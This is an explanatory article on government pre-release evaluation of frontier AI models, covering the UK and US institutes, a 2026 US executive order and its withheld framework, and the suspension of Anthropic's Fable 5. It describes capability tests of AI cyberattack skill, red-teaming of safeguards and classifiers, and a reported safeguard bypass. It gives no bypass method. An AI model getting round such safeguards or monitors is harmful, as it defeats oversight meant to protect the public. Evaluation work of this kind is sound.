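# Government evaluation of frontier AI models before release, and how open it should be

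## What a pre-release government evaluation is and how the practice began

A pre-release government evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a government body runs, or has outside experts run, before the public can use the model. Britain and the United States both set up institutes for this purpose around the time of an international summit in November 2023. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

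Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the best existing ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models on very large amounts of data and sell access to them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes instead of performing one specific task. This makes testing harder than it is for most products. An inspector can check a kettle against its specification, but a frontier model has no list of intended uses to check against, so testers have to decide which harms to look for.

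The reason for testing before release is mostly timing. As Ball and Frazier (2026) pointed out in *Kicking the Tires*, developers learn what a new model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against its misuse have a real chance to prepare. Early government testing narrows that gap. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them after release.

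### What the tests measure

An evaluation can test what a model is able to do, how well its safeguards hold, or both. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The two results may differ widely, since a model might be able to write working attack code and still refuse almost every request for it.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of a capability measurement. The institute started with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such exercises test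 single skills, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These figures could understate or overstate what the model could do in a real attack. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still climbing at the cap, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect better results. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but said it could not be sure whether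 well-defended systems would be at risk. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the industrial part.

Testers often measure capability with the safeguards weakened or switched off because they want to know the worst case. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory and CAISI's parent agency, confirms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The results therefore describe a model that ordinary customers won't use. UK AISI disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse in a round of tests in July 2026, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent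 Security Incidents* (2026) cautioned against applying the findings directly to normal commercial use.

To find out what customers can get the model to do, testers have to leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. This is one form of red-teaming, which a 2023 US executive order defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A full evaluation needs both kinds of test, because a weak model may be harmless even with poor safeguards, but a strong model's safety depends on them.

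### How testing differs from auditing and licensing

An audit examines the company. An auditor might ask who approves a release, whether staff follow the written safety procedures, or how well the company protects the model's parameters from theft. A company can pass every part of an audit and still build a model with a dangerous capability that nobody has noticed.

Under a licensing law, a product such as a new medicine cannot be sold until an authority approves it. An evaluation does not block release. The testers report what they found, the developer decides whether to change anything, and the model comes out on the date the developer chose. An evaluation can supply the evidence for a licensing decision, and it can become de facto licensing without any change in the law if developers wait for officials to signal approval before releasing models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal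 advocacy group, argues that this happened in the United States in 2026. It points to three powers that the president had taken over: setting the standards that models must meet, deciding who gets early access, and deciding when companies may release.

### Five things that may be public or secret

Government reviews also differ in how much outsiders can see. Five elements of a review may be public or secret, and together they determine how transparent it is.

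| Element | Transparent end | Opaque end |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Anyone can read which models the government reviews, by what criteria and within what time | Only officials and the companies concerned know the criteria |
| Participants | The government names the agencies, developers and outside organisations involved | Outsiders learn of them through leaks, if at all |
| Findings | The testers publish results, methods and limits | Results go to officials and perhaps to the developer |
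| Reasons | Whoever delays or clears a release explains why | The public sees only the outcome |
| Appeal | A developer can take the decision to a court or an independent body | A developer can only lobby |

Few reviews are fully open or fully closed in every respect. UK AISI was largely open about its findings on Mythos Preview, publishing the scores together with their weaknesses. CAISI's May 2026 announcement was fairly open about participants but closed about findings. It named three new partner companies and gave the total number of evaluations CAISI had completed, but it didn't identify any tested model or report any results.

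The last two elements matter only where someone in government can hold up a release. Testers who submit a report but have no say in what happens next make no decision that would need reasons or an appeal. Testers in both countries were in this position for most of the period before June 2026, and arguments about openness were mainly about the first three elements.

Secrecy can also be useful, because a full account of how a model broke into a widely used program would help attackers until someone fixed the program.

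### The promises of 2023

Governments first took on this work publicly at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what the participants in the closing session agreed. The participants it lists include ten countries, among them the United States, Japan and France, as well as the European Union and the main Western developers, but not China. Governments accepted an increasing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated before and after deployment, and they planned to share the outcomes with other countries where they could do so safely. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

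Nothing in the statement was binding. It gave governments the task of seeing that models developed in their own countries were evaluated, "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks", and preserved every other government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory. Britain, which tests mostly American models, relies heavily on the second provision.

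The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Britain launched the institute at the summit as the AI Safety Institute, and its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models. The United States also launched an AI Safety Institute, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* lists both among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

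The US government had meanwhile tried compulsion through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if it had safeguards.

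Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing such a model, and set an interim threshold based on the computing power used in training. Companies had to describe their training plans and their protections against theft, and report the results of their red-team tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The section did not require government approval. Companies had to report test results but did not have to submit the model itself, so the testing remained with them.

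### Access by agreement

The US institute later gained direct access to models through voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later identified two gaps: the agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing, and they did not include every frontier developer.

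President Donald Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the compulsory part of the American system. The voluntary part survived because the two memoranda depended on the companies' agreement rather than the order.

Both institutes then changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a narrower focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which no longer included bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

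The American renaming was more combative. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, and complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would still do testing, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. These would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also gained some duties more concerned with competition, which were to assess adversaries' AI systems and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

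### What the two institutes cannot compel

Neither institute can compel a company to provide a model. UK AISI is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned of the limits of relying on goodwill. A company that cooperates by choice can still hold back an unreleased model, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when its own assessment of safety differs from the public one. In practice, access has been good. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. But access depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British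 testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

CAISI's position is weaker than UK AISI's in some respects, even though the leading Western developers are based in the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

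Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could order companies to submit their models. The Defense Production Act lets the government gather information from industry, but they read that power as a minor one, meant for things like finding weak points in supply chains, and they think compelled disclosure of a model fits none of the Act's provisions neatly. They instead proposed a voluntary window of two or three weeks before general release, during which CAISI would test the model and warn the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. They expected developers to accept, if only to avoid being blamed for a cyberattack after skipping a federal test. That expectation is reasonable for large American companies, but less so for developers abroad or those with little reputation to lose.

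### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It was also discussing the model's capabilities with US officials.

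Some analysts thought the company was overselling. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models* mentions studies in which cheaper models did comparably well at finding vulnerabilities. UK AISI's results settle part of that dispute. They show that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at carrying out long attacks on undefended networks, which is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded even the faster trend, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards.

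The White House had spent 15 months removing constraints on AI developers before Mythos led it to change course. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* called Mythos the first model to trigger panic. The timing was awkward because the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. In April, amid the same hostility, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. By early May officials were discussing an executive order on vetting new models and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release.

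On 5 May 2026, a day after the first press reports of those discussions, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI therefore had agreements with five of the largest American developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

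The new terms also moved the work closer to the security agencies. Lutnick's 2025 mandate referred to unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

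## The US voluntary framework of 2026 and what is known of it

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its latest agreements with developers. The order mentions neither CAISI nor those agreements. It created a second route for the government to see new models early and put the security agencies in charge of it.

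Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up this route. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The three departments had to consult the Commerce Department and the White House's cyber and science advisers. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, therefore has no role of its own under the order.

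### Section 3 clause by clause

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A model's usefulness for making biological weapons and its ability to evade human control do not affect whether it is covered, though President Biden's 2023 order included both.

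The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out another possible change, from earlier federal rules based on the computing power used in training to a threshold based on what the model can do. Capability measures danger more directly, but a developer can calculate computing power before training starts, whereas it learns its score on a secret test only when an official shares it. Section 3(a) of the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, goes further and presents the benchmark as one that companies may use to assess their own models.

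The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Giving the NSA this role is contentious because the agency also breaks into foreign computer systems. On a strict reading, the director only sets the threshold, and no clause names the official who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Presumably the director does both.

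Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders. The developer and the government can also jointly select "trusted partners", the organisations that may use the model before general release.

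The purpose of the trusted partners is to give defenders a head start. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive covered models. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview, but under the order the government helps choose partners. The order sets no selection criteria and no limit on the number of partners.

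The framework also doesn't specify what happens when testing ends. It sets no pass mark, doesn't require officials to write a report, and gives nobody the power to ask for a delay.

Section 3(c) confirms that reading by ruling out any interpretation of the section that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law, rather than section 3, to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which also did not depend on section 3.

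Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warned that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Under section 5(c), a common provision in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days instead of 30.

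### When the 30 days end

The government's access period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be long before the public gets it. Section 3(b)(ii) allows access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports wrongly tied the period to public release, including Burg and Worcester's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026) and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The law firm Skadden read the order correctly in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), which expected developers to release models to trusted partners after the access period, rather than to everyone immediately.

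Because of this mistake, readers can miss a possible delay of weeks or months before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners, a group of banks and power companies, on 1 October. Officials could have it from 1 September. The public might get it on 2 October, in December or never, because the order does not limit how long the trusted partners can have the model to themselves.

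The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. The developer also has formal control of the timetable, because the period depends on when it plans to release the model to partners. The order has no procedure for an extension if the testers find something alarming on day 29.

### The draft that Trump dropped

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed more time for review. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft with one part on cybersecurity and another on covered frontier models. The government would use several layers of review to decide which models qualified and then assess them before their public release. The review period under consideration was 90 days, according to Mondaq. The White House pulled the draft on 21 May, hours before Trump was due to sign it.

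It is unclear whether that draft would have forced companies to take part. The website Tech Jack Solutions calls the draft's review mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) is probably more reliable because its reporter had a source familiar with the negotiations. It reports that some people pushed for a mandatory system, but David Sacks, the president's former AI czar and still an adviser, secured a voluntary one with a 30-day window. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the language against licensing.

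The cut from 90 days to 30 may not have shortened the public's wait by the full 60 days. Axios' description implies that the draft's 90 days ended at public release. If so, 30 days of government access followed by 60 days of use by trusted partners would keep the public waiting just as long.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said it had been "complete by the deadline". But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

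White House staff went through the text with industry representatives the next day. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also listed Google. On the same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework and would give details only to companies in the process. US allies were also uncertain, because nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

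Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

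This definition doesn't match the order's very well. The order relies on a cyber benchmark, while "national security risks" could include biological weapons and much else. The order also makes no exception for open-weight models. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company could not tell from the framework alone whether its model was covered.

Axios' sources also said that during the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) took this to mean the developer's employees. If so, the review would interrupt a company's internal use of its newest model, something that many earlier proposals for AI governance had overlooked. But the order calls for protections against insider risk when the government has access,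 so the restriction might apply to government staff, or to both groups.

### Why open-weight models are outside it

The exclusion of open-weight models is the most surprising of the reported terms, because developers cannot recall these models after release. According to Axios, the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models once they are released. Nvidia, which Mitchell calls a top American developer of open-weight models, had staff at the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the exclusion, but neither Axios nor Mitchell reported that he asked for it.

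A voluntary American scheme would have trouble reaching many important open-weight models because Chinese companies make them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. That explains why it doesn't cover Chinese models, but not why it leaves out American open-weight models whose developers might agree to take part.

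Exemption also has drawbacks for those American developers. Fortune reported that some did not know whether they could choose to submit a model, and some worried that customers would move to closed models that seemed to have government approval. The exemption may be temporary, since Mitchell's sources said officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Two of those sources said some companies felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to a framework that would change with the technology.

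### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August. They were the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy asked for the full text of the framework, the names of companies that had joined or might join, and any record identifying the legal authority behind it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework.

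Protect Democracy also wanted the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that section 2(d) of the order had called for. GOLD EAGLE is meant to coordinate AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure as they scan software for flaws, confirm what they find and distribute patches. It doesn't test AI models. The White House launched it on 14 July without naming any participating companies. It appears to rely on a 2015 law, then due to expire on 30 September, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. By early September, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) was reporting a narrower implementation.

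Only ONCD answered the request in substance during August, saying that limited resources would keep it from responding within 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the release of the records by 30 September. Protect Democracy argued that the information would soon go stale, because every new model that passed through the review was subject to rules the public could not examine in time. The organisation's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), calls for rigorous testing of frontier models.

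The science office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The AI commentator Gary Marcus published some of them on 15 September. Marcus (2026) noted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the conversation.

On the same day, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the records on legal authority, and any records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE. ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement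 between the two sides in September.

The reply included a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarised the entries in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
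| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authorities | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information classified for national security. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the government relied on the same 2015 law that supports GOLD EAGLE. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government used Exemption 5 to claim protection for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

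Even without the documents, the index shows that messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing organisations to use unreleased models before they had finished the rules for doing so. The record that the government cites on legal authority is, oddly, a draft of an executive order, dated three days after the White House pulled the May version and nine days before Trump signed the final one. The index lists no later legal opinion and no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

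### The arguments over secrecy

Administration officials have given several reasons for keeping the framework private. In August, according to Mitchell, they cited national security and said the document was still evolving. The government went further in the October letter, saying that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". For the messages about trusted partners, it added that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

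This last reason is fairly persuasive. The customer lists of AI companies are commercially sensitive, and a list of everyone holding an unreleased model with strong hacking skills would help anyone who wanted to steal it. The reason does not obviously apply to the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, if any of those messages, which account for 46 of the 60 pages, contain them.

The argument over the framework depends on the order's wording. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that section 3(a) asks for a classified benchmark, while section 3(b) asks for a framework without calling it classified. It says the organisation is not seeking the benchmark or the threshold. It also quotes the White House official who acknowledged to Axios on 3 August that material could be unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

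The remark is awkward for the government because Exemption 1 applies only to classified information. The government may have classified the framework, or parts of it, after August, or the official who made the remark may have spoken imprecisely. The president's order did not ask for a classified framework, but the agencies may still have had the power to classify one.

The government's other grounds for withholding the framework also have problems. The 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and seems unlikely to cover a set of rules written by officials. The protection for internal deliberations is meant for discussion before a decision, but the White House has described the framework as complete. Hammond called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". The government can reply that the framework is still changing, and its claim about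 presidential communications doesn't depend on whether the text is final.

FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government maintains that none of the 60 pages contains such a part. That is a strong claim about a seven-page document whose treatment of open-weight models the press has already reported.

Many critics would accept partial secrecy. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from Americans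 for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the Center for American Progress. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller developers.

None of this persuaded the White House, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and there has been no public sign of one since.

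### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord concerns how companies are run. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI and attended the August briefing, is not among them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should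 be in place a month before they have common standards to audit against.

It provides for audits of companies, not tests of models, so it adds to the pre-release review without replacing any of it. The White House has also been more open about it than about the review, and has named the companies and announced the dates.

### How open the American arrangement is

On the five-part scale, the arrangement created by the order and the accord is close to the opaque end.

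| Element | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mostly opaque | Anyone can read the order, but the threshold is classified and the government withholds the framework |
| Participants | Mostly opaque | The order names the agencies and the White House has named six companies under the accord, but the trusted partners are secret |
| Findings | Opaque | Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers but have no duty to publish them |
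| Reasons | Opaque | The order does not require officials to explain how they classify a model or choose its trusted partners |
| Appeal | Opaque | The order gives developers no right that they can enforce in court |

The last three scores are based only on the order, and the framework might contain provisions that would change them. For example, it could allow a developer to ask for a second opinion on whether its model is covered. That would help the developer, but outsiders still could not tell whether anyone had used the procedure or whether it worked.

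## How US officials stopped or slowed model releases in 2026

Before the agencies finished the voluntary framework at the end of July, US officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next release. They had no settled procedure for reviewing models. Both companies published statements at the time, and journalists saw two letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but the only sources for most of the phone calls and meetings are anonymous officials and people close to the companies.

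### Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had earlier shared Mythos Preview with defenders.

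Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to potentially harmful requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would, in theory, still not get anything dangerous.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The statement doesn't give the government's share of those hours. None of the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities at once. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government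 did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic for another reason, a dispute over who could use Mythos, which Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe in *The week that changed AI*. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

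### The events of 11 and 12 June

Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the government's order. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the problem. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

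Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The Decoder reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials in response.

| Time on Friday 12 June (Eastern) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5 | An official, speaking to Axios |
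| 1 p.m. | A caller from the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic, speaking to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic's public statement |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Reports by Axios and Fortune |

News reports disagree about when officials gave Anthropic the 90-minute deadline. The Decoder reports that it came with the letter, while Axios and Fortune report that it came before. The earlier timing is more likely because Anthropic says the written order took effect immediately. If so, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic received anything in writing, and officials turned to export controls after the company had let it pass.

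The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company said it had received no previous communication about a national security threat, while the official described hours of talks that morning. Both accounts could be true if those talks were about the safeguards and nobody described the problem as a national security threat until 1 p.m.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

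Lutnick's letter chiefly demanded that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring the models, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, but the letter did not mention American users. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic ignored the requirement.

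The letter applied so broadly because of the "deemed export" rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country. Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a customer in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston or one of its own foreign engineers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

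Officials may well have wanted this result. They had spent the morning asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5 altogether, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they used export controls to get it pulled. Members of Congress soon questioned the use of export controls. A letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department to identify every legal authority it had relied on.

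### The government's reasons and the objections to them

The 12 June letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials and advisers gave their reasons later, mostly through the press and social media. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a flaw in the model, and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

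A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or starting on a fix. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could resolve the first complaint by improving its safeguards, but could do little about the government's systems.

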